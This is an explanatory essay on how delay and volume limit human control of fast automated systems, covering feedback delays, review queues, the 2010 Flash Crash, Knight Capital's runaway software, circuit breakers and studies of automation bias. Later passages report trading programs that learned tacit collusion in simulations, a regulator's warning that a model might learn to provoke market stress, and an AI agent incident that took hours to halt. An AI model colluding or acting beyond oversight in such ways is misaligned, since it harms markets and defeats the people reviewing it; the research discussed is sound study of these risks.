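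Because of the overshoot, a government has to act while its hospitals still look nearly empty. Suppose a country has 5,000 intensive-care beds and 4% of active cases need one, roughly the share in Italy. The beds are enough for 125,000 active cases, but if cases will rise eightfold after the lockdown starts, it has to start at about 15,600.

Casella tuned his model by hand and acknowledged that no theorem extends the limits of the controller he studied to every possible policy. In his data, the epidemic's growth in China and France slowed well before lockdown could have had an effect, possibly because frightened people changed their behaviour. If so, the public responded with a shorter delay than the government.

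Stopping a machine completely can also work when people cannot steer it. In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, up to 2 hours and 50 minutes passed before the company halted its agent. With that delay, proportional correction would fail against any harm that doubled faster than about every two hours. Halting the run requires no such correction, but it helps only if the harm ends when the run does.

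### What a forecast can do

Compensating for a delay requires prediction, as Frank puts it. Someone adjusting an unfamiliar shower turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded, whereas someone who knows that the water takes 20 seconds to arrive makes one adjustment and waits. The engineer Otto Smith built this idea into a controller in 1957. His predictor runs a model of the process alongside the real one, so that the controller can allow for corrections whose effects have not yet appeared. If the model and the delay are exactly right, the limit on $kd$ disappears.

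Growing disturbances are harder to predict. Smith's original design does not work for them, although later versions do. The controller must estimate how much the disturbance has grown since the last observation. If the disturbance doubles every 10 minutes and the information is 30 minutes old, it has grown eightfold, and so has any error in the observation. If the true doubling time is nine minutes, the disturbance has grown tenfold and the forecast is a fifth too low.

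A less ambitious method is to respond to how fast the deviation is changing as well as to its size. In theory this doubles the tolerable delay, to 28.9 minutes in the example, but the margin for error again shrinks to zero as the delay approaches that limit.

Even a perfect model of the process does not predict new shocks. An unforeseen shock still grows eightfold before the first response takes effect, so the system can be badly damaged even if the forecast keeps it stable.

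### How long a case waits for review

The feedback model treats delay as fixed, but when people review cases one at a time, the delay depends on how many cases arrive. The simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. Leonard Kleinrock's textbook *Queueing Systems* (1975) covers it in detail.

Let $\lambda$ be the average number of arrivals per hour and $\mu$ the average number of cases the reviewer can finish per hour. Over a long period, the number of cases in the system rises from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it falls back. If $p_n$ is the share of time with $n$ cases present, then $\lambda p_n = \mu p_{n+1}$. Each additional case is therefore $\lambda/\mu$ times as likely as the one before, and the average number present works out at $\lambda/(\mu-\lambda)$. By a law that John Little proved in 1961, this average equals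 the arrival rate times the average time $W$ that a case spends in the system. Hence

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The table shows the result for a reviewer who can finish 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average cases present | Average time from arrival to decision | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
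| 10 | 83% | 5 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 23 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

The backlog grows without limit even at exactly 12 arrivals an hour, because a reviewer cannot save idle minutes for the next rush. The reviewer's idle time, 17% of the day, keeps the average delay at half an hour, and a manager who filled it with more work would lengthen the delay.

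These are long-run averages. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, the queue takes roughly 190 working hours to approach its average length, so a new review team can look adequate for weeks. Waiting time also depends on how evenly cases arrive. An approximation that John Kingman published in 1961 implies that at high load, perfectly regular arrivals would roughly halve the wait. Real cases often arrive in bunches, which makes the wait longer.

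The model also assumes that reviewers spend the same amount of time on each case no matter how many are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners have less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. A short queue may therefore mean that reviewers are rushing.

If the workload keeps growing, adding reviewers may buy only a little time. Suppose a review body has $s$ times the capacity it needs today, its workload grows at a yearly rate $g$, and its capacity stays fixed. The workload exceeds capacity after

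$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 30% growth, *Flow-by-Flow* calculates, doubling capacity postpones the problem by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in workload postpones it by 11.4. A surge can use up the spare capacity much sooner. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. That is nearly four years of 30% growth in a single month, although the surge may not last.

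*Flow-by-Flow* presents its model as a hypothesis and does not calibrate it. The pessimistic result also depends on review capacity growing by a smaller percentage than workload. If better tools let reviewers properly examine 40% more cases every year, they would stay ahead of 30% annual growth in workload.

### A million decisions a day

One million decisions at five minutes each take 83,333 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for about 10,400 reviewers. They also need spare capacity, but less per person than a reviewer working alone, because a rush of cases can go to whoever is free. The spare capacity a shared queue needs grows roughly with the square root of its size, so a few hundred more people would keep waits short. That holds only if any reviewer can take any case, and dividing the work by language or speciality loses part of the benefit.

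Reviewing a random 1% of the decisions takes about 104 people. If the million decisions include 100 grave errors, the sample contains one on average, and on 37% of days it contains none. To see 95 of the 100, about 9,900 people would have to review 95% of all decisions. These figures are best cases because they assume that reviewers recognise every error they see.

Random sampling is much better at measuring common errors. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, a day's sample would usually contain between 80 and 120 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within a fifth. A month of samples would contain about 30 of the grave errors, enough to roughly estimate their frequency, but the other 2,970 would take effect without anyone checking them.

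A filter that picks out suspicious cases can help considerably. Suppose the 104 reviewers spend 90% of their time on cases the filter selects, and those cases include half of the grave errors. The reviewers then see 50 grave errors a day instead of one. They spend the rest of their time on a random sample of 1,000 cases a day that the filter passed over, to find out what it misses. The sample turns up one grave error about every 20 days. If the filter got worse and missed 75 grave errors a day instead of 50, the reviewers could take many months to notice.

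### What extra time is worth

Even when people can review a decision in time, the delay may cost more than the review is worth. Suppose a decision has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, and deliberation would reduce that chance to 4%. The expected loss falls from 100 units to 40, so the deliberation is worth up to 60. More generally, if deliberation cuts the probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, people can later undo a share $r$ of the loss, and delay costs $c$ per hour, the longest delay worth accepting is

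$$h = \frac{(p_0 - p_1)\,L\,(1-r)}{c}$$

| Situation | Value of deliberation | Cost of delay per hour | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss, no rival | 60 units | 5 units | 12 hours |
| Nine tenths of the loss can be undone | 6 units | 5 units | 1.2 hours |
| Irreversible loss, rival close behind | 60 units | 60 units | 1 hour |
| Nine tenths can be undone, rival close behind | 6 units | 60 units | 6 minutes |

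The rival makes delay so damaging that a careful person can justify only an hour of thought about a loss that would otherwise justify up to 12 hours, even though the decision is just as dangerous. If the rivals could all agree to wait, each could recover some of that time.

The formula gives the break-even point, where the losses from delay cancel the entire benefit of deliberation. The best time to stop is usually earlier, because people tend to learn more in the first hours of thought than in the last. Suppose that every three hours of deliberation remove about 63% of the remaining risk that thought can remove. If delay causes a loss of 5 units an hour, the best time to stop is after about 4.2 hours, for a net gain of 24 units. If the loss is 60 units an hour, even the first minute of deliberation does more harm than good.

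Irreversibility also matters because it removes the chance to act on later information. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it while learning more about the benefits. They showed that the decision should count the loss of this chance even if the decision-maker does not mind risk. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

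A dam, for example, might have even odds of gaining 200 units or losing 100, so building it now would yield 50 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect, the builder could go ahead only in the good case, for an average gain of 100. Even if the delay reduced this by 20, waiting would yield 80, which is still more than building now. But if the builder could remove the dam and undo the whole loss as soon as bad news arrived, building now would yield 100 on average, and there would be no reason to wait.

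Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that invests gives up the option to wait for better information, and it should count the value of that option as part of the cost. In their basic model, if the interest rate and the yearly payout are both 4% and the project's value fluctuates by 20% a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. They also recognised that a firm may have to invest early to forestall a competitor.

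Waiting has option value only if it brings new information that could change the decision. If people can find out whether the dam works only by building it, a year's delay loses 20 units and provides no new information. In such cases, a small, reversible trial is often better.

Waiting can itself also be dangerous. Sandberg, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes a "state risk", which lasts as long as the present situation does, from a "transition risk", which comes from changing it. The possibility of nuclear war is a state risk, and a radical disarmament deal to remove it would carry a transition risk. More preparation makes the change safer but prolongs exposure to the existing danger. In the example above, the 5 units lost per hour of delay could represent a 0.5% chance, each hour, of losing the same 1,000 units.

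### Shared errors, unknown odds and unsettled values

All three models become less reliable when errors are connected. Suppose ten agencies try to correct the same quantity, each with a $kd$ of 0.2. Any one alone would bring it smoothly back to target. Together they have a $kd$ of 2, which is past the limit of 1.57, so the quantity swings more and more widely around its target even though each agency acts cautiously. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they rely on the same misleading summary, nearly 10% may. Shared causes sometimes help, however. If one faulty rule produced all 100 grave errors in a day, finding one could reveal the rest, and the 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one.

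The probabilities are often unknown too. Reviewers can estimate the error rate of a system that makes a million decisions a day from its record, but a decision people face only once has no record. If deliberation cuts the risk by one percentage point instead of six, it justifies two hours of delay instead of 12. Gathering the evidence to tell these cases apart also takes time. Sandberg suggests that when computation is fast, the limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty people will accept. The growth rate of a new disturbance is just as uncertain at first. If the disturbance might double in anywhere from 5 to 20 minutes, the longest tolerable delay is somewhere between 7 and 29 minutes.

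The models also assume a fixed goal. People have to choose the controller's target, decide which errors count as grave, and set the loss at 1,000 units, and deliberation may change their minds about these choices as well as about the odds. A planning committee might start by comparing the cost of two routes for a road and conclude that it had undervalued the neighbourhood both would cross. The committee could not have used the formula to work out in advance how many hours that discovery was worth, because the calculation did not include the loss it discovered.

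## What happened when trading became too fast for people?

Exchanges put a time stamp on every order, so researchers can reconstruct market events that were too fast for anyone to follow as they happened. The best-known is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Nearly five months later, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

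### The Flash Crash

Prices had been falling that day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that used price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used a single algorithm, set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes.

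The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and seldom hold much for long. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually keep, and began to sell it off at 2:41. As other buyers became scarce, they bought and resold contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm's rule counted all these trades as volume, so at 9%, they alone would have justified selling about 2,400 more contracts.

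Meanwhile, unfilled orders to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 and $58 million by 2:45, when the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds.

In the 13 minutes before the low, some investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts net, while others bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 in that time, more than the difference of about 30,000.

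Nanex, a market-data firm, instead blamed floods of price quotes and delays in data feeds. It argued that the fund made most of its sales after the market had reached bottom, according to Golub, Keane and Poon's *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). The staff report's figures support this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the low. But the 35,000 already sold could have contributed to the fall.

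Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used regulators' records of individual accounts to study high-frequency traders. They found that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. The firms often took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, which left slower traders with a worse price. This makes it more expensive for market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, to stay in the market and absorb a sudden rush of orders.

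In 2015, five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

### Why a five-second pause could work

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. The IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, said that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

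The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong, but it could still help by interrupting the trading that was driving the algorithm's sales and giving buyers time to place orders at a price that was not moving. The staff report suggests that prices may have been falling too fast for some buyers to act. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that a pause followed by a coordinated reopening makes traders bring their orders together instead of racing to act first. Five seconds is also long compared with the thousandths of a second in which computers trade.

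The recovery began when trading resumed, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. This suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much as the selling. But this was a single event, and low prices might have attracted buyers even without the pause in trading.

The pause covered only the futures market. In the stock market, many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically in response to the fall, and people had to decide whether to switch them on again. They worried that the data were wrong, that exchanges would later cancel trades, or that there had been some catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

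Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed many of the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some of those orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted because a rule required them to always offer to buy and sell. Shares traded for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. The CME's pause had stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, and CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to require similar brief pauses in all markets.

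### Deciding which trades to cancel

Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., but people still had to decide what to do about the trades made in the meantime. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, agreed to cancel all of these trades that were priced at least 60% above or below the security's price at 2:40. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* puts the total at 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. An investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price therefore did not get the shares back.

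The rules already set a minimum threshold of 10% for events involving five or more securities, but let exchanges choose a higher one afterwards. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2010) found that this process was unclear and had added to the confusion.

The trades were easy to reverse because they were only entries in a ledger. But the prospect of reversal had done harm during the crash. A firm might buy a share at a collapsed price and sell something similar elsewhere to limit its risk. If the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would be left with the sale and a possible loss. Some firms said this risk had made them cautious, so uncertainty about what people would decide that evening helped keep buyers away in the afternoon. The SEC approved clearer thresholds for cancelling trades in September 2010 and a ban on stub quotes in November.

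### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

People could watch the Flash Crash as it unfolded. Johnson and colleagues looked for much shorter events in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in a share's price in less than 1.5 seconds, with at least ten downward ticks before an upward one, and a spike as the same movement upward. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day across the market.

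The sizes of events lasting more than about a second followed a power law, a common pattern in market data in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The sizes stopped fitting this pattern when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice checkmate. The researchers concluded that below these durations, markets enter an "all-machine phase" in which people can no longer influence prices.

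Their model of this change has $N$ traders who watch the last $m$ price movements and choose among $2^{m+1}$ distinct strategies. The ratio of strategies to traders is

$$\eta = \frac{2^{m+1}}{N}$$

When $\eta$ is above 1, few traders use the same strategy, and the size of price fluctuations grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$. When $\eta$ is below 1, traders crowd into the same strategies and fluctuations grow with $N$. The researchers reason that very fast algorithms have to be simple, so $m$ is small. If $m$ is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average more than 60 per strategy. They would often buy or sell together without planning to.

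The model fits the pattern, but the data did not identify who was trading, so the researchers inferred the all-machine phase from timing. They said it would be interesting to see whether other explanations could be found.

Golub and colleagues offered an explanation later the same year. They used almost the same definition, which came from Nanex, and examined 5,140 events in four especially volatile months of 2008 and 2010. They traced 68% of the events to intermarket sweep orders. US rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the prices behind it. A trader using sweep orders must send orders to the best prices on all exchanges and may then trade through the remaining orders on one of them.

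On 7 October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89 in less than 400 milliseconds and then returned at once. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were sweep orders, which can push down the price on one exchange even when buyers on another would pay more. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $20.00. The next buyers on A offer $19.80 and $19.50, while B has a buyer for 5,000 shares at $19.99. Someone using a sweep order to sell 1,000 shares on A must also fill the $20.00 order on B, but may sell the rest on A and push the price there down to $19.50.

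Johnson and colleagues argued that a faulty rule about crashes was unlikely to be the cause, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. That is not evidence against sweep orders as the cause, since they can clear out sellers as easily as buyers. Golub and colleagues found slightly more spikes than crashes.

Sweep orders seem to better explain most of the events in those four months, since they show up directly in the trading records. But the label shows how a trader carried out an order, not why, so crowds of similar algorithms could have sent some of the orders. In addition, 28% of the events fit neither of the two mechanisms that Golub and colleagues identified. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the record to 2014 and 2021, describes the causes as still controversial. The cause matters for policy because regulators can change an order type slowly and in advance,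 but it is less clear how they would make thousands of private algorithms more diverse.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its trading system and could not stop it for 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how an old piece of software caused the failure.

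Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once it had filled the total. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's activation signal, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, orders sent to that server activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because no count stopped it.

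Knight received 212 customer orders through that server and made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, the position would have passed the limit in under a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

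Staff then tried to find the fault while Knight remained connected to the market. One attempt was to remove the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers too. Their mistake shows why it can be safer to stop a system before trying to understand what is wrong with it. Forty-five minutes was ample time to disconnect the router, but Knight had no procedure for doing so. It also had no automatic check comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, which would have caught the error even if nobody understood it.

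The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. This was the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges. Knight survived only with emergency funding from investors and merged with a competitor in 2013.

### What investors gain from fast trading

Automation has also made ordinary trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction in 2003 of software to update displayed prices, which staff had previously done by hand. The exchange introduced it earlier for some shares than for others, which let the researchers separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices that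 investors pay to trade immediately. Displayed prices also reflected new information better.

The effect was clear for large companies but not for small ones. The study covered a period of mostly rising prices and did not settle whether algorithms would help as much in a falling market. The Flash Crash suggests that they may not, since many automated buyers withdrew when sellers most needed them. Even so, Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little harm to the market's ability to direct money and spread risk. Saving a cent on each of millions of daily trades could outweigh the losses from a rare crash, especially if exchanges cancel the worst trades.

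These gains came from replacing manual work with software. Making the software another thousandth of a second faster does not necessarily bring similar benefits. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million project for a transatlantic cable that would save 5 milliseconds.

### Halting a share or a whole market

The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 they required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so the Flash Crash did not trigger them. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Trading was halted on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on one of them, 16 March, the index still closed 12% down. A halt gives people time to check the news and raise money, but it cannot restore prices when the bad news is real.

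Regulators also introduced trading pauses for individual shares. A share may now trade only within a band around its recent average price. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

These pauses worked badly on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, according to an SEC research note later that year. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper. That morning many of the underlying shares had opened late or stopped trading, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth and held back from trading. The prices of some large funds briefly fell by more than a fifth, although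 the shares they held had fallen much less.

Pausing shares one by one interfered with the trading that links prices. Exchanges later changed the procedure so that, after a halt, the exchange where a share is listed reopens it with an auction before other exchanges resume trading it.

A known threshold can also encourage panic, because people rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

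### Ending the race for speed

Circuit breakers deal with extreme events, while other reforms aim to reduce the everyday advantage of being slightly faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue that the race for speed arises because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

When news changes the value of a share, a market maker needs to cancel its old quote before somebody trades against it. If five equally fast firms try to trade at the old price, the market maker cancels in time only one time in six. It widens its spread to cover the losses, so ordinary investors pay more to trade. Making all six firms faster leaves the odds unchanged. Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between E-mini futures and a fund that tracks the same index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011,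 but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

One proposal is frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A firm that is faster by a time $\delta$ benefits only if news arrives in the last $\delta$ of an interval of length $\tau$, which happens in a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of cases. With an advantage of 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) and an interval of a tenth of a second, that is one case in a thousand. In the rest, every firm has time to react, and those that want to trade must compete on price.

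The US exchange IEX, which the SEC approved as an exchange in 2016, uses a simpler delay, often called a speed bump. Incoming orders pass through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. During that delay, IEX updates the prices of certain resting orders that follow the wider market, so a faster trader cannot trade against them at an old price. The original delay did little to protect fixed-price orders, because a market maker's message to cancel one had to go through the same coil.

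Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the cost of the race for speed in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They had records of every message sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data omit. Firms raced over a large company's shares about once a minute, and each race was typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms took part in most of them. The researchers estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating from the London data, they estimated that races cost investors in shares around the world about $5 billion a year.

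Few large exchanges have adopted batch auctions for continuous daytime trading. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and an exchange that switches to batch auctions when its rivals don't may lose business to them. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years but moved to continuous trading in 2020.

Neither IEX's delay nor batch auctions would bring people back into individual trading decisions. A person who takes a second to react would need a delay nearly 3,000 times as long as IEX's. Batch auctions also would not have prevented the Flash Crash, because an algorithm that ignores price can sell in one auction after another.

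### Artificial intelligence in trading

Most of the algorithms in these events followed fixed rules written by people. Newer systems can learn their rules from data, which makes their behavior in unfamiliar conditions harder to predict. The International Monetary Fund reported in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that more than half of patent applications on algorithmic trading since 2020 involved AI, up from 19% in 2017, though firms may not be using the technology they are trying to patent. The fund expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but possibly more volatile under stress, and advised authorities to review circuit breakers.

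In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that firms relying on the same few models and data sources might trade alike. This resembles the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model, although the systems firms use can be far more complex than the strategies in that model. If many firms' systems respond to a shock by selling, the market can run out of buyers even if each firm has passed its own safety tests.

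In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anybody intending this. The committee presented this as a risk, not something it had observed. Simulations provide some evidence that trading programs can learn harmful behaviour without instructions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that programs learning by trial and error could come to trade less aggressively against each other, which kept their profits high. The programs did not communicate, so an investigator looking for an agreement would find none. Real markets have more participants and change more often, which may make such behaviour harder to learn.

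In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms said that only 2% of their AI uses made decisions entirely without people. However, the survey covered all financial services, not just trading, and a conventional trading algorithm can act alone without counting as AI.

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked data on how firms used it. An exchange can halt trading after a sharp fall without knowing which models were selling, but regulators who lack that information may struggle to tell whether the models will sell again when trading resumes.

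## How well do people oversee high-volume automated decisions?

Stock exchanges no longer ask people to approve individual trades, but courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and software companies still rely on people to check what a machine recommends or has already done. Experiments and a few studies of real workplaces suggest that reviewers catch some errors, miss many, and judge their own performance poorly.

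### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence, time, authority, a practical way to change the outcome, and the competence to judge the case. If any one of these is missing, the rest can be useless. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a case from 2020, when Ofqual, the English exam regulator, used an algorithm to set grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

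From 2017, police in Durham used a software tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers remained free to decide for themselves, but observers noted that they frequently followed the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that people hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be right, and because they feel less qualified than a system that handles complex data. Where staff rely heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it decided alone.

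### Why review gets worse under load

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Experience only partly protects against this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

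Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Someone who reviews a fairly reliable automated system also sees errors rarely. Making the system more accurate reduces the total number of errors, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

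People tend to review requests for approval less carefully when they get many of them. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible because the alerts were irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss them without reading. Coding agents, which write and run software, can also ask for permission at each step. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them had probably switched from reviewing each action beforehand to monitoring the agent as it worked.

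Some users of generative AI do stop paying attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users. One described watching YouTube while an agent worked. Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it was mostly answers such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Some chose to check less on unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

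Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to step in when it fails but removes the practice that would prepare them to do so. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study involved only 19 doctors and had no control group, so other changes over the same months may explain the drop.

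People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills that job requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and then take a quiz on it. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and those without one scored 67%. This suggests that completing work with AI is weak evidence that a person could check that work, though a quiz taken right after the tasks doesn't measure what people would know after a year on the job.

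### Risk scores in pretrial decisions

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial. Many courts give judges a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how such scores affect the people who see them.

The researchers first trained a model on the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, using five facts such as age and number of earlier arrests. Nearly 30% of these defendants had missed court or been arrested again. Given one defendant who had and one who had not, the model ranks the first as riskier about two times in three, a rate similar to that of the tools courts use.

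The researchers then recruited 554 people online. Each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk for each on a scale from 0% to 100%, with higher pay for better estimates. A random group also saw the model's score. For each defendant, the researchers calculated the score's influence as

$$I = \frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

where $c$ is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, $t$ is the average of those who did, and $r$ is the score itself. If people say 30% unaided, the score says 50%, and people who see it say 40%, the influence is 0.5.

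Participants who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. The score also had a 25.9% stronger effect in raising risk estimates when the defendant was black. When participants departed from the score, they were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did if the defendant was black. Testing a scoring tool on its own could not reveal these biases, because they arise in the people who use it.

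In a second set of experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added decisions about loans and varied how they presented the score. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than when they had no score. But no version led people to rely on the score more when it performed well and less when it performed badly, so they were not much use as a check on it.

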